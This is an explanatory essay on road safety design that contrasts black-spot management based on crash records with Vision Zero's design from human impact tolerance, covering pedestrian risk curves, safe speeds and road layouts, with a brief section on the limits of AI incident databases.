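# Designing for safety from tolerance limits instead of accident records: from the Safe System in road traffic to AI resilience

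## Learning from crash records and designing from human limits

In October 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road safety policy whose goal is that eventually no one will die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Other countries use the same design approach under the name Safe System. Engineers who follow this approach accept that people make mistakes. They work out how much force the human body can survive, then choose speeds, road layouts and vehicles that keep the force in foreseeable crashes below that level. They can therefore correct a dangerous road before anyone dies on it.

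Road authorities have traditionally waited for crashes, counted them, and repaired the places that had the most. Many still do so for part of their work. The choice between this approach and designing from human limits also comes up in any other field where people must guard against harm that is rare, badly recorded or new, which now includes AI.

### Counting crashes and treating the worst sites

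A black spot is traditionally a place where crashes concentrate. Elvik (2007), in *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management and safety analysis*, describes the usual routine. Staff collect accident reports, pick out the sites with many accidents, look for a common pattern and visit each site. If they find a cause they can address, they propose a treatment, rank it against the other candidates, carry it out and check whether accidents fall. Norway officially defined a black spot as a location at most 100 metres long with at least four recorded injury accidents in five years.

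Such programmes can be large. In Flanders, according to *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, the authorities had rebuilt 406 of 809 listed locations by the time of the study. The programmes are attractive because they direct money to places where people have been harmed, and because anyone can read a map of crashes. PIARC's *Crash-Based Identification (‘Reactive’ Approaches)*, part of the World Road Association's safety manual, recommends such maps for persuading politicians and the public. It also warns that a simple crash count is biased towards busy roads and does not account for severity or chance.

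Chance is the most serious of these problems. Imagine 1,000 identical junctions, each with a long-run average of one serious crash a year. If crashes occur independently, the number at each junction follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of *k* crashes is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!, where λ is the average (here 1). In a typical year, about 368 junctions will have no crash, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, 61 will have three and 19 will have four or more. Those 19 will have about 80 crashes between them and look like black spots, though they are no more dangerous than the rest. The following year they will have about 19 crashes in total, on average. If an authority put up new signs at all 19, crashes there would typically fall by about three quarters even if the signs had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

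Real junctions differ in how dangerous they are, so a high accident count is some evidence of danger. To see how strong that evidence is, Elvik constructed a population of 1,000 sites with average accident numbers ranging from 0.2 to 4, and treated the 50 sites that averaged 4 as the true black spots. He then counted how many of those 50 an analyst would find from the recorded accidents alone.

| Accidents needed to flag a site | Sites flagged | True black spots found | False alarms | True black spots missed |
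|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 172 | 45 | 127 | 5 |
| 4 | 66 | 28 | 38 | 22 |
| 6 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 40 |

With a threshold of four accidents, more than half of the flagged sites are false alarms and nearly half of the true black spots are missed. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but leave more black spots undetected, and lowering it would do the opposite.

Norwegian evidence suggests that engineers who study each site may still struggle to tell real defects from chance. Elvik took 700 one-kilometre road sections that had recorded at least four injury accidents in four years. Their average fell from 6.82 accidents to 5.16 over the next four years, a drop of 24%, which he attributes to regression to the mean. Engineers commonly take the dominance of one type of accident as the sign of a real local defect, but accidents fell by 22% on sections with such a pattern, close to the 26%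 fall on the others. Elvik calculates that chance alone would produce 138 of the 292 patterns. He also quotes a 1982 warning by Brüde and Larsson that an inspector who knows of many accidents at a site can nearly always point to some deficiency.

Evaluations of black spot treatment suffered from the same error. Elvik (2017), in *Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge*, reports that no such study before 1977 controlled for regression to the mean. Among the published studies he compared, those with no controls attributed a 55% fall in injury accidents to treatment, while those that controlled for regression to the mean, long-term trends and the migration of accidents to neighbouring sites found no effect. Road authorities therefore spent decades learning from results they could not trust. Rebuilding a bad junction may still help, because a naive before-and-after comparison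 can exaggerate a real benefit. In a worked example from Elvik (2007), a treatment with a real effect of 21% shows up as a 43% reduction in such a comparison.

There is a partial cure. The empirical Bayes method, which the engineer Ezra Hauer developed for road safety, combines a site's own count with the number that a statistical model predicts for similar sites:

expected accidents = *w* × (model prediction) + (1 − *w*) × (recorded accidents)

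The weight *w* depends on how well the model accounts for differences between sites. In one of Elvik's examples, the model predicts 6.45 accidents, the site has recorded 15, and *w* is about 0.32. The best estimate is then 12.29, so the site is worse than similar sites, but by less than the recorded count alone would indicate. Elvik found that this method identified hazardous sites better than any other he compared. Of the eight countries and regions whose black spot practice he reviewed in 2007, only Portugal used it, and only in part.

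### Where the records run out

Better statistics remove a bias, but they still depend on crash data, and the worst crashes are thinly spread. Minnesota has 22,000 miles of paved secondary roads in rural areas, with 13,000 intersections and 19,000 curves. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Systemic Approach Training Slides*, no location there had more than one severe crash a year, so there was no black spot to treat, although 60% of the state's severe crashes happened on local roads. PIARC's *Proactive Identification* cites research showing that high-risk locations in the Netherlands accounted for 10.5% of fatal and hospital in-patient crashes in 1987–89, 6% a decade later and only 1.8% in 2006–08. Part of that decline may reflect success, since authorities had presumably rebuilt many of the worst sites, but the remaining deaths then occur in places that a ranking by past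 crashes will not pick out.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) looks for road features associated with severe crashes instead of clusters of crashes. Severe crashes seem randomly located, but their risk factors are, in FHWA's words, "strikingly consistent", so an authority can treat every road that has those features, whether or not anyone has crashed there. This approach already relies less on the crash record of each site.

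Crash records are also incomplete. Engineers depend mostly on police reports, and what the police record can change for reasons unrelated to safety. In 1995, Austria stopped recording accidents that caused only property damage. Its 2002 guideline still kept a black spot definition that counts such accidents (five of a similar type within a year), so in practice analysts there have to rely on injury accidents. Rizzi and Strandroth add in *Road Safety Analysis* that a fall in police-reported crashes does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, because some may have become too minor to report.

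Crash records also become outdated. Rizzi and Strandroth point out that a new vehicle technology may take 10 or even 20 years to reach its full benefit, because old cars leave the road slowly. An analyst who estimates that benefit from past crashes is using data from traffic that will have changed by then. In Sweden, for example, deaths among car occupants fell sharply after the turn of the century, but mainly in head-on crashes, as median barriers spread and cars improved. Crash records from the 1990s would therefore be a poor guide to the deaths that remain.

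### "Zero"

Claes Tingvall had just become director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration when the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, made her yearly visit on 26 January 1995. She asked how many deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target, and he answered "Zero!" Tingvall recalls in *Vision Zero* that the room went quiet. The administration weighed safety against travel time and cost like any other benefit, and a target of zero ruled out that trade-off. The minister, who had a background in occupational safety, liked the idea. That evening the head of the administration told Tingvall that a safety director who talked about zero should not expect to stay long.

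Tingvall was a participant in these events, and he says his account is not objective. He admits that he had no worked-out plan when he gave his answer, but he did have a recent insight to build on. Shortly before the visit, he had walked in on a colleague's presentation about roundabouts. Compared with ordinary intersections, they cut the risk of death for car occupants by more than 90% but had little effect on crashes with minor injuries. Drivers at roundabouts still made mistakes and hit each other, but at speeds and angles at which a modern car could protect them.

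Tingvall and his colleagues turned this into a rule for design. As Tingvall and Haworth (1999) put it in *Vision Zero*, no foreseeable accident should be more severe than a person can tolerate without long-term loss of health. Minor injuries and damaged cars fall mostly outside the policy, so a safe intersection may have more accidents than the one it replaces. Engineers can apply the rule by rating a road on its roadsides, lane separation, intersections and unprotected users, and comparing the result with the speed of the traffic. Tingvall and Haworth explicitly present this rating as an alternative to finding problems through accidents.

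The group also wrote five ethical rules for the people who build and run roads, borrowing from medicine:

- They must do everything in their power to prevent death and serious injury.
- They must act on tested experience from the start.
- They must apply the best solution known.
- They must decide whether to change a road by the risk it poses and the harm it could do.
- They must accept that responsibility for every death or loss of health rests with whoever is responsible for the system's design.

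The fourth rule can be applied before any crash has happened. Tingvall and Haworth quote a further rule that forbids exchanging life and health for other benefits to society. Economists objected to that rule from the beginning.

The shift in responsibility was probably the more radical part. Traffic law had always focused on the road user who broke a rule. Under Vision Zero, road users must still follow the rules, but if they fail to, whether from ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must do more to prevent deaths. Tingvall recalls that the sentence giving designers this duty was so controversial that it went in and out of the government's draft from one day to the next. It stayed in, and all parties in parliament voted for the policy. The duty remains more moral than legal, however. Drivers must obey a detailed international code, but Tingvall complains that no comparable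 "road rules" bind road providers. The milder name, Safe System, came from Australia, where the head of the Victorian road authority hated the idea of Vision Zero and his safety director, Eric Howard, or someone on Howard's staff, renamed it.

Preventive design existed before 1995, and being preventive does not make a design sound. Elvik discusses a set of Scandinavian planning principles from 1970: reduce traffic conflicts, separate pedestrians and cyclists from cars, and arrange roads in a hierarchy. Several countries included these principles in their design standards with hardly any evidence of their effect, and their inventors did not consider that road users might behave differently on simpler roads. Vision Zero has a better basis in one respect, because researchers can measure what a human body withstands, but road users might also change their behavior in response to its designs.

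### Load, limit, margin and boundary condition

Applying the method beyond roads requires general definitions of *load* and *tolerance limit*. The load is the force or demand placed on whatever is being protected. In a crash it is the energy of the impact; elsewhere it could be the current in a power line or the number of cases that reach a court each week. The tolerance limit is the load beyond which a body, machine or institution suffers serious harm or stops doing its job. For a pedestrian struck by a well-designed car, Tingvall and Haworth put it at a speed of roughly 30 km/h. Risk rises gradually with load, so setting a single limit also means choosing how much risk to accept.

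The *margin* is the distance between the load that designers expect and the limit. According to PIARC's *Safe System*, kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 20 km/h carries less than half the energy it does at 30. Margins can also shrink without anyone deciding that they should. Elvik observes that bigger and faster vehicles have steadily reduced the safety margins of older roads.

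A *boundary condition* is an assumption that must hold for the limit to be safe. The early Swedish model assumed a car rated four stars for crash protection and a sober driver who wore a seat belt and kept to the speed limit. If car occupants don't wear seat belts, the figures for them no longer apply. Tingvall and Haworth concede that it may be unrealistic to make roads safe for unbelted occupants.

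Designing from human limits still requires crash data. Researchers derive the relation between impact and injury partly from real crashes, and Swedish investigators study fatal crashes in depth. But a finding about the human body applies more widely than a count of crashes at one junction, because engineers can use it at a crossing where no car has yet hit anyone.

### Incident records for AI

So far, the safety records kept for AI are of the older kind, like crash records. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. People submit the reports, largely as news articles, and editors check them and group them by event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers possible incidents automatically from the news. Both databases depend largely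 on what journalists notice, whereas Austrian police must fill in a form after every injury accident on a public road. The databases also lack an equivalent of traffic counts, which would show how often people use each system. Without that, nobody can calculate an incident rate, and a rise in entries may reflect more harm, more use or more press interest.

The figures also age much faster than crash statistics. Developers now replace their leading models within months. By the time enough incidents accumulate to reveal a pattern in one model, many of its users may have moved to a successor with different abilities and faults. A single well-documented case can still be valuable. Rizzi and Strandroth argue this for roads, where one crash of an unfamiliar kind may be reason enough to act on the whole system. But a single case cannot show how common a problem is or whether the next model will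 share it.

Road engineers avoided a similar difficulty because the human body stays much the same while cars change. Preparing for AI in the same way would require similarly stable limits in the people and institutions it affects, such as the number of filings a court can read in a week or how long a bank's customers can manage without payments. It is much less certain for institutions than for the human body that such limits exist and that anyone can measure them before a failure.

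## How the body's tolerance for impact is measured

Researchers have been measuring the human body's tolerance for impact since the 1940s. They first studied people who had survived forces that seemed certain to kill them, and later tested volunteers on rocket sleds. Most of today's evidence comes from statistics on real crashes.

### Falls, sleds and energy

Hugh De Haven, an American inventor, looked into air crashes during the First World War and noticed that structures inside the aircraft repeatedly caused the same injuries. He also noticed that people sometimes walked away unhurt from crashes that looked fatal. To find out how much force the body could take, he collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls. In 1942 he published an analysis of the forces in eight of these falls, from heights of 50 to 150 feet (15 to 46 metres).

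Someone who hits a surface at speed *v* and stops over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 50 km/h, stopping within 5 centimetres means about 200 g, or 200 times the acceleration of gravity, while stopping within 50 centimetres means about 20 g. Designers could therefore save lives by changing what people hit. De Haven later reckoned that hitting a surface at 50 mph (80 km/h) could put less force on the head than slipping on ice, if the surface gave way by five or six inches.

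*Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall* (Snyder, 1963) extended the method to 137 people, aged from 18 months to 91 years, who had survived falls of up to 275 feet and landings at up to 79 mph (127 km/h). Both collections left out everyone who had died, so they show what impacts a body can survive but not how likely survival is.

Experiments let researchers control the force. In the late 1940s the US Air Force doctor John Paul Stapp took charge of a rocket sled in California. Time's *The Fastest Man on Earth* describes his task as finding the human tolerance to deceleration so that engineers could design better aircraft harnesses. Textbooks then gave the limit as 18 g, according to Popular Science's *John Paul Stapp, a Real Life Rocket (Sled) Man*. Volunteers had made 74 runs by June 1951, and Stapp took the worst of them himself. On his last run, in 1954, water brakes stopped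 him from 632 mph (1,017 km/h) in 1.1 seconds. The deceleration held at about 25 g and peaked at 46.2 g. It injured his eyes, but he recovered completely.

The textbook limit was wrong largely because it ignored how the body was held. The NASA literature survey *Human Tolerance to Rapidly Applied Accelerations* names adequate restraint of the torso and limbs as the main variable, ahead of the direction of the force, how quickly it builds up and how long it lasts. Stapp's limit therefore applied only to people in a good harness. It also came from volunteers, whom no experimenter could deliberately push to serious injury.

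William Haddon, a physician who ran the US highway safety agency and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gave this work a general theory. *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (Haddon, 1973) treats injury as a transfer of energy in amounts and at rates that damage the structure receiving it. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) compares this to the medical account of infection, with energy in place of the germ. The energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical, electrical or radiant. Haddon's theory identified energy transfer as the load that safety engineers had to measure and control.

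That load is hard to state as a single number for car occupants, because the vehicle and its seat belts filter the force before it reaches the body. Pedestrians have no such filter (Stigson, Kullgren and Andersson, 2022, *Rural Road Design According to the Safe System Approach*), so researchers can use the speed of the car at impact. Jake Olivier, a professor quoted by UNSW (2019), compares an impact at around 30 km/h to falling off the roof of a house. A free fall reaches that speed after about 3.5 metres and 50 km/h after nearly 10.

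### From a crash scene to a risk curve

A risk curve gives the probability of a particular harm at each level of load. To draw one for pedestrians, researchers need the impact speeds and injuries from many crashes, and they have to reconstruct most of the speeds.

Rosén and Sander's *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves* describes how the German In-Depth Accident Study estimates impact speed. Its teams go to the scene and record skid marks, the point of collision and where the car and the pedestrian came to rest. In about 85% of pedestrian cases, they calculate the impact speed *v* from the braking distance *d* and the estimated deceleration *a*, using *v* = √(2*ad*). A car that brakes at 7 m/s² and stops 10 metres past the point of collision must have been going about 43 km/h at impact. Because the formula takes a square root, typical errors of 10%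 in both the distance and the deceleration produce an error of only about 7% in the speed.

Rosén and Sander estimated the typical random error at less than 15% of the true speed. To see how such errors affect a risk curve, they added more error to the data, observed how the curve changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. Random errors flatten the curve and make high speeds look somewhat safer than they are, but the curve hardly changed below 50 km/h.

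Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, or MAIS, is the grade of a person's worst injury, so MAIS3+ means at least one injury graded 3 (serious) or higher. These grades are an imperfect measure of lasting harm. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review of the evidence, notes that some life-changing leg injuries score only 2, and that even a neck injury scored 1 can have long-term effects.

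Each crash then supplies a speed and a yes or no: the pedestrian suffered the stated harm or did not. Researchers usually fit a logistic curve to these data:

P(*v*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a + b*v*)</sup>)

The curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. The constant *a* sets its overall height, and *b* sets how fast risk grows with speed. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of harm (the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it does not) by e<sup>b</sup>. In an earlier analysis of 490 German pedestrians, 36 of whom died, Rosén and Sander estimated *a* at −6.9 and *b* at 0.090. Their formula gives a risk of death of about 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 18% at 60 km/h.

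### Why older studies overstated the risk of death

Fitting the curve directly to the crash files would overstate the risk, because investigators are more likely to hear about and study a crash if someone was badly hurt. Suppose cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at a certain speed and 100 of them die, so the true risk is 10%. If investigators record every death but only one in ten of the survivors, their files will hold 100 deaths and 90 survivors, and the risk will appear to be 53%. De Haven's data on falls had the opposite bias, because he collected only cases where the person survived.

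Researchers correct for the excess of severe cases in their samples by weighting each case to match national figures. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, used 422 American cases from 1994–98, of which 15.6% were fatal, compared with 8.3% among all comparable pedestrians nationwide. He therefore counted each person who died as about 108 people and each person with light or no injuries as about 265.

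*Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, by Rosén, Stigson and Sander, found that every study it covered from before 2000 relied on data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries. Those studies estimated that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h had a 40% to 90% risk of death. Later studies, which used better data or weighted it to correct for the bias, put the risk at about 10%.

The case for low speeds holds after the correction. If the bias is the same at every speed, it multiplies the odds of death by a constant and leaves *b* unchanged, so the corrected curve is lower but the odds rise just as steeply with speed. Rosén and Sander still find that the risk of death is about five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. The correction does change the estimated benefit of braking from higher speeds. By the German formula, braking from 80 to 60 km/h before impact cuts the risk of death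 from 57% to 18%. Such braking seemed almost pointless in older work, which implied that hardly anyone survived an impact above 60 km/h.

### A worked example from American roads

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) includes all the numbers needed to recalculate its curves. The two IIHS researchers analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a passenger vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. Of these, 149 came from Michigan and 53 from California, New Jersey and Texas. For the Michigan crashes, experts simulated each collision at different speeds until the simulated pedestrian struck the vehicle and moved as the physical evidence indicated. The researchers also measured the height of the bonnet's leading edge, the point around which a pedestrian might pivot.

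Weighting reduced the share of pedestrians with MAIS3+ injuries in their sample from 56% (113 of 202) to about 25%. The 54 people whose worst injury scored 4 or 5 count as little more than five people in the weighted analysis.

For serious or fatal injury, their formula is P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where

z = −0.460 + 0.091*S* + 0.039*H* − 0.119*M* + 0.029*A* + 0.002*S* × *H*

The inputs are mean-centred, so each is a value minus its sample average. *S* is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, *H* is the bonnet height minus 85.25 cm, and *A* is the pedestrian's age minus 42.42 years. *M* is 1 for a man or 0 for a woman, minus 0.59. When height, age and sex are at their sample averages, *H*, *A* and *M* are zero and the risk depends only on speed. At 30 km/h, *S* is −12.79, so z is −0.460 − 1.164 = −1.624 and the risk is 16%.

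The table gives the results for several speeds. The car and pickup truck columns use the median bonnet heights in the sample, 75 cm and 109 cm.

| Impact speed (km/h) | Average age and vehicle | Average age, car | Average age, pickup | Age 70, average vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 8% | 6% | 15% |
| 24 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 30 | 16% | 15% | 21% | 30% |
| 40 | 33% | 26% | 52% | 52% |
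| 50 | 55% | 41% | 81% | 73% |
| 60 | 75% | 59% | 95% | 87% |

The paper's discussion puts the risk in an average case at 62% for an impact at 50 km/h and 37% at 40 km/h. The formula gives 55% and 33%. Either way, the risk falls by about two fifths.

Vehicle height matters little at low speeds but a great deal at higher ones. Monfort and Mueller explain that a tall front strikes the torso directly, above the pedestrian's centre of gravity, and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. But the evidence for the exact size of the effect is thin. The sample included only 18 pickups, and the finding that height steepens the curve for serious injury only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Height had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Below about 23 km/h, the formula gives a slightly lower risk for the pickup than for the car, which more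 likely reflects sparse data than a real advantage.

The comparison with Germany supports the explanation based on vehicles. Lubbe and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,242 German pedestrian cases from 1999–2020 and, as the Road Safety Foundation reports, found that a 46-year-old pedestrian has a 10% risk of MAIS3+ injury at 29 km/h. The American curves reach the same risk at speeds 20–40% lower than the German ones. But when Monfort and Mueller drew a separate curve for an ordinary American car, it came close to the German one, which is based mostly on crashes with cars. So American and German bodies seem to tolerate about the same impact, and much of the gap comes from differences in the vehicles that hit them.

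### A limit without a step

A pedestrian's "tolerance limit" is the speed at which the risk reaches a level that someone has chosen. The risk is already 7% at 20 km/h and rises smoothly from there, with no threshold at 24 km/h or any other speed. Some institutions may behave differently and have a real tipping point, as researchers have reported for crowded hospitals.

That level is commonly a 10% chance of MAIS3+ injury, which *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016) calls a critical threshold in Safe System discussions. Autoliv, the car safety equipment company that employed Lubbe and colleagues, recommends its speeds on the condition that a 10% risk of serious injury is acceptable. That risk is high for a policy that aims at zero, since about 100 of every 1,000 pedestrians hit at exactly the "safe" speed would be seriously injured or killed.

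The choice of 10% is largely practical. Road Safety Foundation explains that data on serious injuries become scarce at lower levels of risk, which makes the results less reliable. The American formula is also unreliable at low levels of risk. For an average pedestrian, it gives a 1.3% risk of serious injury from a vehicle at 0 km/h, so no speed would satisfy a limit of 1%. This figure is an artefact, because a logistic curve never reaches zero and the fit depends mainly on faster crashes. Even after weighting, the curve describes crashes that came to the attention of the police and leaves out unreported bumps, so it probably still overstates the risk at low speeds. The World Bank has nonetheless proposed speeds based on a 1% risk, using other studies.

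Estimates of the 10% point also differ. Jurewicz and colleagues put it at about 20 km/h for pedestrians, compared with 24 in the American study and 29 in the German one. A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 29 km/h as at 20. Part of the disagreement is real, because the studies cover different vehicles and people, and part comes from their methods. The research is not precise enough for a road authority to treat any of these figures as a physical constant.

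### What carries over to a new road

Researchers build these curves from crash records, but engineers can use them at a new junction before any crashes have happened there. They need only estimate the speed at which vehicles would hit pedestrians, and adjust for the pedestrians' ages and the vehicles' shapes.

Risk curves can also go out of date, though more slowly than crash counts. Monfort and Mueller compared their results for deaths with an updated version of Tefft's results, which was based on American crashes from two decades earlier.

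| Risk of death | Tefft, crashes of 1994–98 | Monfort and Mueller, crashes of 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.8 km/h | 50.3 km/h |
| 25% | 52.3 km/h | 59.2 km/h |
| 50% | 65.3 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| 75% | 77.2 km/h | 77.1 km/h |
| 90% | 87.9 km/h | 85.9 km/h |

At the 50% level and above, the two curves are within 3 km/h of each other, even though cars and medical care have changed a great deal. At the 10% level they are more than 11 km/h apart. The estimates are therefore least stable near the bottom of the curve, where designers look for their limits.

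Monfort and Mueller had expected American pedestrians to be at greater risk than in the 1990s, because vehicles have grown. They suggest that the older sample may have hidden the change, since it included cargo vans and had a larger share of pickups than theirs (13% compared with 8%). SUVs rose from 19% to 35% of registered American passenger vehicles between 2010 and 2023. A risk curve that ignores vehicle height will become less accurate as the fleet changes in this way, but including height allows the curve to be recalculated for the new fleet.

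Age matters as much as the vehicle. The American formula reaches a 10% risk at about 31 km/h for a 20-year-old and about 15 km/h for a 70-year-old. Tefft similarly found that a 70-year-old hit by a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph (56 km/h). A speed limit based on a 10% risk for the average pedestrian therefore exposes many older people to a much higher risk. Neither study covers children, so road authorities can't use either curve to set limits outside schools. Tefft left out those under 15 because too few had died for analysis, and Monfort and Mueller left out those under 16 because the threat from a tall vehicle depends on the height of the person it hits.

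### Designing where no dose is harmless

Slowing traffic from 50 to 40 km/h greatly reduces pedestrians' risk of serious injury, even though both speeds are above a limit of 24 km/h, because the risk rises gradually with speed instead of jumping at a sharp limit. For an average pedestrian, each km/h of reduction lowers the risk by about 2.3 percentage points near the middle of the curve, at around 48 km/h, compared with 0.8 points at 24 km/h. An authority that cannot get traffic down to the chosen limit therefore still has good reason to bring it closer.

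Designers can also combine a speed limit with other protections. Even if automatic brakes don't prevent a collision, slowing a car from 50 to 30 km/h before it hits someone cuts the risk from 55% to 16%. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* summarises Haddon's strategies as producing less energy, changing how it is released, separating people from it, and making people more resistant to injury. A softer bonnet spreads the same energy over a longer distance, much as loose ground did for some of De Haven's survivors. Pavements and traffic signals keep people and vehicles apart in space or time, and they work at any speed as long as the separation holds.

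Radiation protection faces a similar problem. Regulators assume that any dose of ionising radiation carries a risk proportional to its size. They set a maximum dose and also require operators to keep exposure as far below it as is reasonably achievable. Meeting the limit therefore does not end the duty to reduce harm, and the same reasoning suits a road where one in ten injured pedestrians is still seriously injured or killed at the "safe" speed.

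## Turning injury limits into speed limits and road layouts

A risk curve gives the chance of injury at each impact speed, but road authorities control speed limits and road layouts, not impact speeds. To apply the curve, designers consider every type of crash that could happen on a road and change the speed limit or the layout until people could survive each one without serious injury.

### From crash types to a safe speed

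In *Utilising Human Crash Tolerance to Design an Interim and Ultimate Safe System* (2022), Truong, Strandroth and colleagues turned injury limits into speed limits and road layouts for the Australian state of Victoria. They listed the types of crash on each kind of street, such as cars hitting pedestrians, side impacts at junctions, head-on crashes and cars running off the road. For each type, they looked for the impact speed at which the risk of serious injury reaches 10%. They then combined road features, vehicle equipment and a maximum travel speed until no type of crash exceeded its limit. The list of types came from three years of Victorian crash records, but the design applies to every street of the same kind.

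Designers can keep a crash below the injury limit by slowing traffic, separating road users or absorbing some of the energy. For example, a country road might have a 90 km/h speed limit, no barrier between the two directions, a crossroads, and a bus stop where children cross. Cars could collide head-on anywhere, hit each other side-on at the crossroads, or hit a child at the bus stop. The road authority could address all three risks by cutting the speed limit to 30 km/h along the whole road, but journeys would take much longer. It could instead build a central barrier, a roundabout at the crossroads and an underpass at the bus stop, and let traffic keep its speed in between. Tingvall and Haworth describe mobility as a function of safety, meaning that people may drive faster on a safer road.

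Truong and colleagues prefer measures that work whatever the driver does. A seat belt reminder helps only if people respond to it, whereas an interlock keeps the car from moving until they buckle up. A rumble strip may alert a driver drifting out of the lane, but a wire rope barrier holds the car back even if the driver does nothing.

### The speeds of 1999

Road safety strategies around the world have relied on the speeds that Tingvall and Haworth proposed in 1999. The last column, added here, gives a car's kinetic energy at each speed relative to its energy at 30 km/h.

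| Road and traffic | Highest safe travel speed | Energy compared with 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h | 1 |
| Cars can hit each other side-on at junctions | 50 km/h | 2.8 times |
| Cars can meet head-on | 70 km/h | 5.4 times |
| Cars can hit only the road's own fixtures, such as barriers | 100 km/h or more | 11 times or more |

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 50 km/h it has (50/30)² ≈ 2.8 times the energy it has at 30 km/h. This is also why a little extra speed matters so much in an emergency. Suppose a driver at 30 km/h brakes and stops just short of a child. A second driver, at 50 km/h, starts braking at the same spot and just as hard. The brakes remove the same amount of energy over the same distance, so the second car hits the child at √(50² − 30²) = 40 km/h. If both drivers needed the same time to react, the second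 car would hit the child even faster, because it would travel further before the brakes came on.

Car occupants can survive faster crashes than pedestrians because the car's front crumples and their belts hold them. They have less protection in side impacts, where only a door separates them from the other car. Tingvall and Haworth's speeds therefore hold only if cars follow best practice in design and every occupant wears a belt. They also treated travel speed as impact speed, which is cautious because many drivers brake before they crash.

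Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, including Tingvall, say in *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (2023) that no data existed to validate the table's speeds when the table was drawn up, and they describe the speeds as aspirations. Researchers later tried to measure outcomes on roads that met the conditions, but failed because speed data were incomplete and car models differed too much in safety.

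Authorities often justify the speeds with three curves that Per Wramborg published in Sweden in 2005. The Road Safety Foundation says it is unclear what data he used or whether the people in the crashes wore seat belts. The curves cover only cars and only deaths, although Vision Zero also covers serious injuries. According to Truong and colleagues, the original speeds allowed at least a 10% risk of death.

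### How a roundabout works

At an ordinary crossroads, a driver who misses a red light can hit another car squarely in the side at full speed. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, counts 24 points where vehicle paths conflict at such a junction, compared with 4 at a single-lane roundabout. The roundabout's central island blocks the straight path through, so every driver has to slow down and steer around it.

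The curve largely determines the speed. A driver going around a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* experiences a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. If drivers tolerate about 2 m/s², they will take a bend with a 100-metre radius at about 50 km/h and one with a 30-metre radius at about 28 km/h. *Intersection*, a guide from the International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP), recommends an entry path with a radius of no more than 100 metres. According to SWOV, the effect is weaker when there are extra lanes or when approach roads do not meet the roundabout at a right angle.

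Roundabouts also change the angle of impact. Two cars that each travel at speed *v* and meet at an angle θ have a closing speed of 2*v* sin(θ/2), and the energy available to crush them grows with the square of that speed. At 50 km/h and a right angle, the closing speed is 71 km/h. At 30 km/h and 30 degrees, it is under 16 km/h, and the crushing energy is about one twentieth as great.

Drivers can still misjudge a gap at a roundabout, so the Swedish Transport Administration's *Roundabouts* recommends traffic lights when the main aim is fewer accidents, and a roundabout when the main aim is fewer serious injuries.

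### How a 2+1 road works

Head-on crashes are one of the main dangers between junctions. In the 1990s Sweden had many two-lane roads 13 metres wide. *Swedish Vision Zero Experience* (Bergh, Carlsson and Larsson, 2002) describes them as having 3.75-metre lanes and 2.75-metre hard shoulders. Traffic flowed well on these roads, but fatal accidents were a problem.

That width is enough for three lanes and a barrier. On a 2+1 road, one direction has two lanes and the other has one, alternating along the route. Drivers overtake where they have two lanes, so they never need to cross into oncoming traffic, and the barrier keeps them from doing so by mistake.

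A barrier can be fairly light because it has to redirect a vehicle, not stop it. The Swedish Transport Administration's test load for a cable barrier is a 10-tonne vehicle hitting it at 70 km/h and an angle of 15 degrees. Only 70 × sin 15°, or 18 km/h, of that speed is directed at the barrier, which accounts for about 7% of the vehicle's energy. A 1.5-tonne car that drifts into the barrier at 100 km/h and the same angle hits it with less than a third of the test energy. The cables flex as they catch the car, which spreads the force over a longer distance.

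But a barrier that gives way needs space. The University of Kentucky's *Median Barriers on Undivided Roadways* warns that such a barrier may bulge into the opposing lane when hit, and that it needs a gap at every intersection. Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in *Vision Zero*, add that the authority has to find alternatives to left turns, as well as other routes for pedestrians and cyclists, which it sometimes neglects.

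Sweden installed its first median barrier in the summer of 1998, as a pilot that met with considerable scepticism. According to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Median Barriers*, the chosen stretch had already had many fatal accidents, so the crash record still influenced the choice of site. The later policy in the administration's *Speed Management* does not depend on crash records. It allows a speed limit above 80 km/h on a rural road only if opposing traffic is kept apart, but exempts roads with little traffic. This exemption does not follow from human tolerance, because a head-on crash at 90 km/h is just as violent on a quiet road. The authority in effect accepts such violent crashes there because they are rare.

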